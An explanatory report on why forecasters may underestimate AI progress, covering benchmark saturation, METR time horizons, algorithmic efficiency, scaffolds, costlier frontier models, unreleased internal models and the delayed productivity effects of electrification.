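# Why forecasters may underestimate gains in AI software that few people see

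## What does it mean for a gain in AI capability to be invisible?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT score each new version on tests of mathematics, science and programming. The scores often rise months before the improvement reaches a widely used product, and even longer before it affects workplaces or economic statistics. Some writers on AI think this delay leads the public, policymakers and even professional forecasters to expect too little of the technology. Their critics reply that the hidden improvements may be smaller than the tests suggest, or that low forecasts have other causes.

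*Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, Garrison Lovely's 2025 essay in TIME, argues that AI progress had "become invisible to most people" rather than stalled. Its main example is o3, a model that OpenAI announced on December 20, 2024. o3 fixed close to 72% of the faults in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software, while the best system a year earlier had fixed 4.4%. It also solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, a set of several hundred advanced math problems, against a previous best of about 2% (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Yet around the time of the announcement, the Wall Street Journal, WIRED and the New York Times ran headlines suggesting that AI was slowing down, and many mainstream news sites did not mention o3 in the weeks that followed.

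Those headlines had some basis. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had suggested in November that making models bigger no longer brought proportional gains. OpenAI got its gains with o3 by letting the model use more computing power on each question instead. In *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, a post in the Obsolete newsletter that accompanied the essay, Lovely acknowledged that one way of building AI might be stalling just as another took off. An accurate story about bigger models could therefore leave a reader with a mistaken idea of AI as a whole.

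Lovely's essay originally cited a preprint by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as evidence that AI might already be speeding up science. Toner-Rodgers (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, described a large American firm that introduced an AI tool at random among 1,018 of its scientists. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, which led to 39% more patent filings. MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked in a footnote, added that nobody should rely on the findings. MIT asked the preprint server arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn, and arXiv removed it, according to an editor's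 note to *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025), The Atlantic's podcast episode about the study. TIME later cut the passage from Lovely's essay.

The test scores did not depend on that study, so the claim that AI systems were improving stands. The claim that they were already changing scientific work lost its only measured example. The essay's remaining evidence of effects is a remark by Google's chief executive that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, but a share of code is a poor guide to how much more useful software Google produced. People who trusted the study credited AI with effects that nobody had shown, which is the opposite of the mistake that worried Lovely. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists a Congressional Research Service report among the documents connected with the case, which suggests that the study's figures had reached advisers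 to the US Congress.

### The terms

The *capability* of an AI system is what it can do when someone sets it up well and tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a stricter definition from philosophy, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds "in specific conditions", and the conditions can matter a great deal. ARC Prize, which runs a puzzle test that most people find easy, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that o3 scored 75.7% at about $26 a puzzle, and 87.5% at about $4,560 a puzzle when it used 172 times as much computing power. A person would solve a puzzle for roughly $5. Both scores measure o3's capability, but a subscriber couldn't work out from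 them what to expect for a monthly fee.

*Deployment* means putting a capability to use in products and work. OpenAI deployed o3 on April 16, 2025, nearly four months after announcing it, in a version that differed from the one ARC Prize had tested. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through users, firms and countries. ChatGPT grew from 1 million users in 2022 to more than 800 million weekly users by January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026).

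An *invisible gain* is a rise in capability that most observers cannot notice from their own use, the news or economic statistics. Even a publicly announced gain can be invisible. OpenAI announced o3's scores in a public broadcast. A programmer who follows such events would have seen the jump on SWE-Bench the same day, but someone who uses a chatbot for recipes would have noticed no change.

A *benchmark*, such as SWE-Bench Verified, is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems. Scores cannot exceed 100%, which makes them awkward for tracking progress over many years. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

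In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation explains how it arrives at such a number. For most tasks METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs an AI system six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the probability of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b ln t

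The numbers a and b come from the fit. At a success rate of 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is e^(a/b). At 80% the left side is ln 4, so the horizon is e^((a − ln 4)/b), which is always shorter. The time horizon measures how hard a task the system can do, not how long the system runs, since AI systems usually finish several times faster than people. When a system has a two-hour horizon at a 50% success rate, its chance of success can still vary widely between two-hour tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and varied from run to run on the others.

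METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main figures: the newest models finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of these tasks have checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

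The *median forecast* of a group is the middle one when the forecasts are ranked. If five people expect a benchmark score of 20%, 30%, 40%, 70% and 90%, their median forecast is 40%. A *superforecaster* is someone with a proven record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, usually on world events such as elections and wars. That record may not carry over to questions about software.

### The argument, and what would test it

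Lovely's essay is a warning more than a proof, but the reasoning behind it has four steps:

1. Capability rises before deployment.
2. Most observers see only deployment.
3. They judge the level and speed of progress from what they see.
4. Their forecasts therefore come out too low.

To test whether AI capability rises before deployment, one needs to compare the date when someone first measured a skill with the date when ordinary users had access to it and were using it. For o3, the wait for release was nearly four months, and adoption took longer. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that 14% of the people who used a paid ChatGPT Enterprise account each month had never tried its reasoning feature, which builds on the same approach as o3. The company calls the gap between what its tools can do and how typical users use them a "capability overhang". Capability would not run ahead of deployment if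 developers released every system as soon as they had tested it and customers adopted it at once.

There would also be no lead if the tested skill were of little use outside the test, which is how sceptics read OpenAI's figures. The German technology outlet heise online remarked in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* that the company's warning is also advertising, and that AI may not yet be ready for deployment everywhere. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), thought talk of a gap looked like a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI lacked clear "product-market fit", meaning a product that plainly meets a demand. OpenAI found that a heavy user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much reasoning as a typical subscriber, but its figures cannot settle the dispute because it did not measure what the typical subscriber would have gained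 from using more.

Whether people see only deployment depends on who they are. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) reported a 2026 post in which Andrej Karpathy, who formerly led AI work at OpenAI and Tesla, wrote of "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability". Karpathy thought many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point the year before and let it shape their views too much. The fuller text on Thread Reader adds that free and outdated models do not reflect what the newest systems can do. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, gave the example of ChatGPT's voice mode, which ran on a much older and weaker model even though people might expect the AI they can talk to aloud to be the smartest. That model gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff.

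The argument that forecasters underestimate gains they don't see applies to professional forecasters who read benchmark results only if benchmarks miss those gains, or if the gains are in models that developers have not announced. A survey that recorded which systems each respondent had used and which results they had read about would show how many people the argument covers.

An experiment could test whether using better AI changes how people judge it. Researchers would give one random group an hour with the strongest system and another group an hour with an old free chatbot, then ask both how good the best AI is and how fast it is improving. If the answers matched, first-hand experience would not be driving people's judgements. Even people who follow AI closely can underestimate it. In June 2024 Lovely, who reported on AI, predicted that the next generation of models would disappoint, and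 wrote that he had seen only marginal improvements since GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of March 2023. He later said he had been wrong. But even a close observer had little to go on that June, because OpenAI did not release o1, the predecessor of o3, until September. His mistake therefore doesn't rule out poor visibility as a cause of underestimation.

Low forecasts alone do not show that people underestimate AI gains because few people see them. Forecasting tournaments, whose entrants put numbers on their expectations before the outcome is known, provide a record of errors, but a forecast can also be low because its maker distrusts dramatic change or expects a shortage of computer chips. If visibility is the cause, the people who see least should guess lowest, and everyone should do worse on the gains that are hardest to see. Specialists with daily access to the best systems should do better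 than everyone else, and if they err by just as much, the cause is something else. A run of forecasts that came out too high would refute the conclusion. Forecasters who know about the delay before gains appear in products can also avoid the error by ignoring products and continuing the recent rate of change in test results, a method called trend extrapolation.

### Three things a forecast can be about

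Whether a forecast is too low depends on what was being forecast. A forecaster may predict what AI can do, such as the best FrontierMath score at the end of next year. Others may predict how much people use it, such as the share of office workers who give it a task every day, or its effects, such as the number of patents a firm files, the number of people it employs, or a country's growth rate. Bengio and colleagues note that the social impact of a given level of capability depends on where people deploy AI systems, how they use them and how others respond.

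A forecaster can therefore be wrong about AI's capability, its use or its economic effect and still be right about the others. A person who expected o3 to solve 5% of FrontierMath was badly wrong about capability in December 2024, but could still have been right that almost nobody outside OpenAI was using o3 that month. Someone who believed the Toner-Rodgers figures overrated AI's effects, and perhaps underrated its benchmark scores. Firms had to rebuild their factories before electric motors made them much more productive, so an engineer in the 1890s could have been right about the motors and wrong by decades about when productivity would rise. Errors can also cancel, so a forecaster who thinks AI is half as capable as it is, but expects firms to adopt it twice as fast as they do, may predict its economic effect quite well.

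Much of the disagreement over invisible progress comes from people answering different questions. Lovely's strongest evidence is about capability, while Evans was talking about use and demand. Test scores can rise steeply even when the market for chatbots is weak.

### Today's level and the rate of change

A forecaster can misjudge how capable AI is today or how fast it is improving. Suppose the time horizon of the best system doubles every D months, and an observer knows only products that are L months behind it. The observer then underestimates the best system's time horizon by a factor of 2^(L/D). At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a one-year delay makes that factor about ten. But if the delay stays at one year, the time horizon of those products also doubles every 3.6 months, so the observer judges the speed correctly. The observer's forecasts would be consistently a year late.

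The speed of progress looks wrong only if the delay grows. If the delay grows by g months each month, a true doubling time of D months appears to be D/(1 − g) months. With g = 0.5, for example, a true doubling time of 3.6 months appears to be 7.2 months. When g reaches 1, the observer sees no progress, as with the people Karpathy describes who tried a free chatbot once and never went back.

Mistakes about the speed of progress grow over time. In January 2026 OpenAI still gave a doubling time of about seven months. A forecaster who started from the right level but assumed seven months, if the correct figure was 3.6, would be too low by a factor of three after one year and more than nine after two.

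Even specialists who work directly from test results can be more certain of how fast AI is improving than of how capable it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even a steady doubling time needs careful interpretation, because equal multiples of the time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

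A survey that asks people to predict an AI score two years from now also needs to ask what the best system scores today. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether a person misjudged current capability or the pace of progress.

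## Which gains go unseen, and who fails to see them?

Some gains in AI are visible only to people who give it long or specialist work, and others only to people inside a single company. The resulting error can be a small factor or a large one.

### Everyday questions already had good answers

The economist Tyler Cowen separated easy projects from hard ones in *How to think about AI progress*, a September 2025 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. Developers finish the easy projects first. The best chatbots already answer many everyday questions almost perfectly, such as how many r's are in "strawberry", so those answers have little room to improve. Other questions, such as "what is the meaning of life?", are too vague for the answers to get much better. AI is still improving steadily on hard problems in biology and mathematics, but Cowen expected the benefits to take years to reach daily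 life, partly because new drugs must pass clinical trials and win approval. He thought people who complained that progress had stalled were mostly wrong.

METR's time-horizon curve illustrates how little a casual user would notice when an AI system improves. The formula can be rearranged to give the odds of success on a task as (h/t)^b, where h is the system's 50% time horizon and t is the time a person needs for the task. Suppose b is 1, a value chosen for illustration, and the time horizon doubles from two hours to four. The chance of success on a one-minute question rises from 99.2% to 99.6%, so a person who asks three such questions a day would go from one bad answer every 40 days to one every 80. On a four-hour task, the chance rises from 33% to 50%, and a person who delegates half a day's work at a time would notice that within a week or two.

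Some gains also make AI itself harder to notice. In a December 2026 study in *Our latest work*, the research group Epoch AI's list of its publications, Luke Emberson and Amreeta Das reported that American adults recognised pictures from early versions of the image generator Midjourney as AI-made about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance. People who don't realise a picture is AI-made have no reason to think about how good image generators have become.

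Few people can judge AI's work on the hardest problems. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists at the Federal Reserve Board, gives AI's recent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem as an example of AI speeding up research. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a solution. Most people can learn that experts were impressed, but they can't check the argument or compare it with what AI could do a year earlier.

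Cowen's division leaves out the large middle ground of ordinary professional work, where AI's answers are neither nearly perfect nor too advanced for most people to judge. When Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own staff's tasks in November 2026, none met its standard for an employee. People can see improvement there as long as they give AI such work and keep trying after it fails.

### Tests fill up

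Specialists who rely on test scores can also miss gains when a test becomes too easy. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of about 16,000 questions on many school and university subjects, was a standard test of chatbots for several years. Random guessing earns 25%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

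Progress on such a test appears to slow down well before the ceiling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a model's score with this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α describes how sharply scores respond to capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A small rise in C adds points in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the current score. This product is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so the same improvement adds about a fifth as many points at 95% as at 50%. If capability rose at a constant rate, a reader comparing scores from year to year would think progress had slowed to a fifth of its former speed. Converting scores to log-odds corrects for the curve, but not for questions whose listed answers are wrong.

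To follow progress over many years, Ho and colleagues put 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale. They could estimate the tests' relative difficulty because many models had taken several of the same tests. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 1.60 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 2.65. The researchers found that each extra unit corresponds to a time horizon about 40 times as long. By that conversion, the length of task that the best models could complete grew about 48-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while GPT-4 had fewer than seven points left to gain on MMLU.

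The combined scale leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and it covers few of the tasks that people are paid to do. Because it is a single number, it also hides specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, than their overall capability predicted, and lower on GeoBench, a test that uses images. A programmer and a person who works with images could therefore reasonably disagree about how good Claude was.

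Even on this scale, a change in the pace of progress takes time to detect. When Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling of the pace, their method needed two to three months of new results to detect it. When they simulated steady progress, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. In the real data, they found that capability grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar result for the group's own index, which uses the same approach.

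Writing harder tests gets more expensive as models improve. In the title of METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure". METR times skilled people on most of its tasks, so a hundred tasks that each took a person a working week would require 4,000 hours of paid work, about two years of one person's time, even with only one person per task.

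### Better methods leave little to photograph

Data centres are hard to hide because they need land, power lines and billions of dollars' worth of chips, all of which analysts can count. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A better training method, by contrast, may be only a few pages of code. According to Carollo and colleagues, AI companies test new methods in many small training runs and use the successful ones in the final large run. An outsider watching the data centre could see that the chips were in use, but not whether the experiments had worked.

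Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the computing power needed halved roughly every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year.

Ho and colleagues estimated the rate from their combined scale with this equation:

C = k ln F + b

F is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, k is how much capability a developer gains by using more of them, and b is the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. They then calculated b for the leading models of each period and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The computing power needed for a given capability therefore fell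 by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, of which better methods supplied about 0.3. By this estimate, an observer who counted only chips would miss more than half of the gain. The uncertainty is large, however. The LLaMA 2 family alone implies a fourfold saving each year and the LLaMA 3.1 family a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from no saving to a factor of 50. The share of the gain that came from methods could be anywhere between a fifth and nine-tenths.

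In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) got a lower figure by looking at the cost of running models instead of training them. They collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and worked out what each model cost to run on three benchmarks. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. Part of that fall came from competition between companies, so they turned to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which therefore sell for close to what they cost to operate. After they also removed the effect of cheaper chips, about a threefold saving each year remained.

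Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, reported a much faster fall of 13-fold a year, because they measured the whole fall in price without separating its causes. A reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level exam in physics, chemistry and biology, for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for four hundredths of a cent a question. The longer report behind the article, Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. A reader of the article, Nils Lehr, objected that AI companies lose money and that investors may be paying for part of the fall. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to about fivefold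 a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new level of performance until rivals catch up.

The sixfold, threefold and 13-fold estimates therefore measure different things (training, running costs and prices). A developer can also cut one cost by spending more on another. Reasoning models, for example, score higher because they do more calculation on each question, so they look efficient to someone who counts only training.

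Another reason for disagreement is that some methods help little in a small experiment and a great deal in a large training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a method might save a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and a factor of four at 10^25. Real experiments show a similar pattern. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates that ten years of new methods might have saved only a factor of 20 for very small models, less than the factor of 32 from better hardware, while an estimate based on large models was 22,000. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published data and recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data saved a factor of 12 and better model designs a factor of 3.7. If the two multiply,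 the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han warn that clean data may matter less for large models, and that better designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible. Their experiment also could not include methods that companies had kept secret.

Staff at the companies know those methods. On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some of the company's records in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had become the main source of growth in capabilities, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish said the same day that outsiders had often overestimated such figures. 自由時報's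 *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report, adds that McCandlish credited better algorithms with much of the recent gain in AI generally. Outsiders had apparently assumed that capable models must have taken large amounts of computing power.

The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10^26 operations. Finding better methods also takes computing power. Kaplan called it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, artificial training data and later stages of training. Someone who tracks chips can therefore see that a company can do a lot of research, but not what the research has found.

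Even a good measure inside a company can miss gains. Developers first train a model to predict text in a stage called pretraining, and its remaining error is the *pretraining loss*. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Kaplan objects that judging models by their loss ignores this later stage. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149.

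Loss can also improve faster than test results. METR found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen between four and ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in the years before, without a matching speed-up in test results. Researchers disagree about why. The models may have abilities that nobody has yet drawn out or tested, or lowering the loss may improve abilities less than it used to.

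### Better tools around the same model

A model can become more useful even if its developer doesn't change it. Programmers write software around it, often called a scaffold, that gives it instructions, lets it search files or run code, and sends it back to correct mistakes. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 95% of the time, it will complete the whole task correctly about 60% of the time. If a scaffold catches and repairs half of the mistakes, the success rate rises to 97.5% for each step and about 78% for the whole task. These figures are invented, but they show why small repairs matter a lot in long tasks and hardly at all in a one-line question.

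Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, from February 2025, allows for this by giving two forecasts for each benchmark. The lower one assumed a basic scaffold (the tools, instructions and software around the model), and the higher one assumed that programmers had improved it. The forecasters used a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers, and then used that rating to predict its benchmark score.

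Extra computation at the time of use works the same way, as o3's two scores on the ARC puzzles showed. Ho and colleagues warn that test settings often differ from product settings. This can make a public product look weaker than the model inside it, and it complicates comparisons between companies. Anthropic scored its own models on AECI in their best internal configuration but tested OpenAI's models as the public gets them, so some of Claude's advantage on that index may come from the difference in set-up.

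People who type questions into a chat window are unlikely to notice better scaffolds, because the model's name stays the same. Forecasters who track model release dates can miss them too, since a new scaffold may arrive months after the model and without an announcement.

### The best models cost more to run

Roodman and Bye measured falling prices for a fixed level of performance, but the best performance has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the leading models rose by a factor of three to 18 each year, as models grew and did more reasoning for each answer. When the researchers held the cost of a test constant, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions, improved only about half as fast, so a person on a fixed budget could see only about half of the progress in the headline scores. The difference was much smaller for mathematics and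 programming tests.

Falling prices do bring each level of performance to free users eventually, and a simple calculation gives a rough idea of the wait. If the best model costs R times as much per answer as a company will spend on a free user, and the price of that performance falls by a factor of s each year, the wait in months is

12 × ln R / ln s

If R is 10, the wait is about 11 months at Roodman and Bye's rate of 13-fold a year, and about 17 months at fivefold a year, the lower end of Gundlach and colleagues' range. At METR's latest rate, the time horizon doubles three times in 11 months, so a free user would be using a system with an eighth of the best one's time horizon. Companies can shorten the wait by accepting losses on free users, and the very fast early fall in prices may shorten it too.

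People can pay for a strong model without learning what it can do. Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June 2026, found that AI use was growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but most firms used it lightly or not at all. They cite a March 2026 poll by Epoch AI in which fewer than 6% of consumers who used AI used open-weight models. Most of the public therefore depends on what a few companies offer and what they charge.

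Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, an October newsletter from Epoch AI, reported that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. That should make progress easier to see, but only for some users. Someone who asks AI for a dinner recipe every day gets hardly any evidence about what it can do in a long programming task.

### Companies have stronger models than they sell

Kaplan's article also showed how far a company's private models can be ahead of its products. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on AECI. Three unreleased models scored 175.8 in August 2026, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. The November model was the strongest that Anthropic's staff were using.

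The lead of 6.9 points is larger than the 4.7-point gap between Fable 5, from June, and Fable 5.1, from August. The private models improved by 3.5 points a month between August and November, so the lead equals about two months of progress. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, someone who knew only the released model would underestimate Anthropic's best by a factor of about 1.5. The free user in the earlier example was wrong by a factor of eight. In late 2026, at least for this company, people were likely to make larger errors by relying on an old or cheap model than by not knowing about the private one.

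A private model may matter more than its score suggests if the company uses it to build the next one. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledged that the world can't see what happens inside AI companies. It proposed that the companies publish figures including the share of their research that AI performs. Governments could also require this kind of disclosure.

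METR has had a closer look at Anthropic's progress than any member of the public, because its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data from the company. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had before October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports an estimate of 1.9-fold for AECI scores. METR thought that AI's help with research had probably caused much of the speed-up, but it had no decisive evidence.

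Readers cannot check that judgement, because Anthropic, which had the right to remove private information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions and say where the cuts affected them. It added that much of the missing evidence was ambiguous, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

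Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what such cuts can hide. In the public version, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. There the company's central estimate was just below two, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public version's number was not far off, but it left out the company's own doubt, which outsiders learned of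 only when METR published in November.

Outsiders could see some of the speed-up without private data. In a late entry in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that Epoch AI's public index showed the pace of Anthropic's progress roughly doubling in late 2025. OpenAI's models had made a similar jump in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited that jump to AI assistants, which were not yet good enough. nostalgebraist therefore suspected that Anthropic had gained from the same change in training about a year later.

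The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic adopted a better training method once, its models should now improve steadily at the new speed. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, each new model could help build the next one sooner, and the pace could keep rising. Test scores from a single year are consistent with both explanations. Evidence of how much of the research AI did would help distinguish them, but much of the evidence METR relied on is not public.

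Even the companies see one another's work only from outside. When Kaplan compared Anthropic's models with OpenAI's, he had no index score for OpenAI's unreleased November model. The table shows who can see each kind of gain.

| Kind of gain | Who can see it | Who tends to miss it | When it comes into wider view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on longer or harder tasks | People who give AI long or specialist work | People who ask short everyday questions | When products take on tasks that those people need done |
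| Higher ability on a test that models already pass | Analysts who combine many tests or write harder ones | Readers of a single well-known score | When a harder test becomes standard |
| Better training methods | Staff of the company that uses them | People who judge progress by chips and data centres | Partly, when outsiders estimate the savings from public models |
| Better tools around the same model | Programmers and testers who try new tools | People who use a basic chat window, and forecasters who follow only model releases | When developers build the tools into ordinary products |
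| Stronger but costlier models | Subscribers who choose them for demanding work | Free users, and firms that use AI lightly | After roughly 11 to 17 months, if the best model costs ten times what a company will spend on a free answer |
| Unreleased models | Company staff and, in part, invited evaluators | Everyone else, including rival companies | On release; Anthropic's lead in November 2026 was worth about two months of progress |

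## Why did electricity and computers take so long to show in productivity figures?

Someone who never reads test results may still judge a technology by what it does for the economy, and that evidence can come very late. American factories began to run machinery with electric motors in about 1883, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until after 1919. Firms bought computers in large numbers in the 1980s, while by one measure US productivity barely grew. The economic historian Paul David made the comparison famous in a 1990 article, which the website *The Dynamo & the Computer* summarises. (A dynamo is a machine that generates electricity.)

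Electricity and computers are *general-purpose technologies*, meaning that people use them across the whole economy, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) worry that economists apply the label too freely. One list includes the waterwheel, the railway, the laser and mass production, and they doubt that history has been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

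*Total factor productivity* (TFP) is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. Economists calculate it by subtraction:

TFP growth = output growth − (labour's share × growth in hours worked) − (capital's share × growth in capital)

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) gives figures for American manufacturing that allow a rough calculation of growth in total factor productivity (TFP). This is output growth minus the growth in hours worked and in capital, each weighted by its share of income. From 1919 to 1929, output grew by 5.1% a year, hours fell by 0.5% and capital grew by 0.7%. If workers receive 0.7 of income and the owners of buildings and machines receive 0.3, round numbers chosen for illustration, TFP grew by 5.1 + 0.35 − 0.21, or about 5.2% a year. The same calculation for 1909 to 1919 gives 3.5 − 1.61 − 1.65, or about 0.2%. Because TFP is what remains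 after the subtraction, it also includes any errors in the other figures.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Devine reconstructed the electrification of factories from engineers' journals of the time. In most American factories before the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel turned metal line shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the line shafts to shorter shafts, and those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, even if only a few machines were working, and friction used up between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop. Fires could also spread between floors through the holes for the belts.

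The earliest electric factories replaced only the engine and kept the old system of belts and shafts. In 1895, one motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms this way. Manufacturers knew the system well, and a new motor required changes at only one end of it. A shoe factory in Maine kept the arrangement until 1962.

In the 1890s some firms divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in perhaps 40 workshops. With this *group drive*, a manager could stop one workshop while the others kept running, and a breakdown affected only one group. Factories typically used 20% to 25% less coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so even a 25% saving cut total costs by less than 1%.

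The larger gains came with *unit drive*, in which each machine has its own motor. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to meet its own machine's highest demand, and it usually cost more to install. But engineers no longer had to arrange machines around shafts, so they could place them in the order of the work and materials moved only a short distance between steps. With no shafts or belts overhead, cranes could lift heavy parts anywhere in the building, and workers had better light and cleaner air. Roofs and walls no longer had to support heavy shafting, so firms could put up lighter buildings. Firms also had less reason to stack floors to keep the shafts short, and many built single-storey factories. In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers that electric drive often raised output by 20% or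 30% with the same floor space, machines and number of workers.

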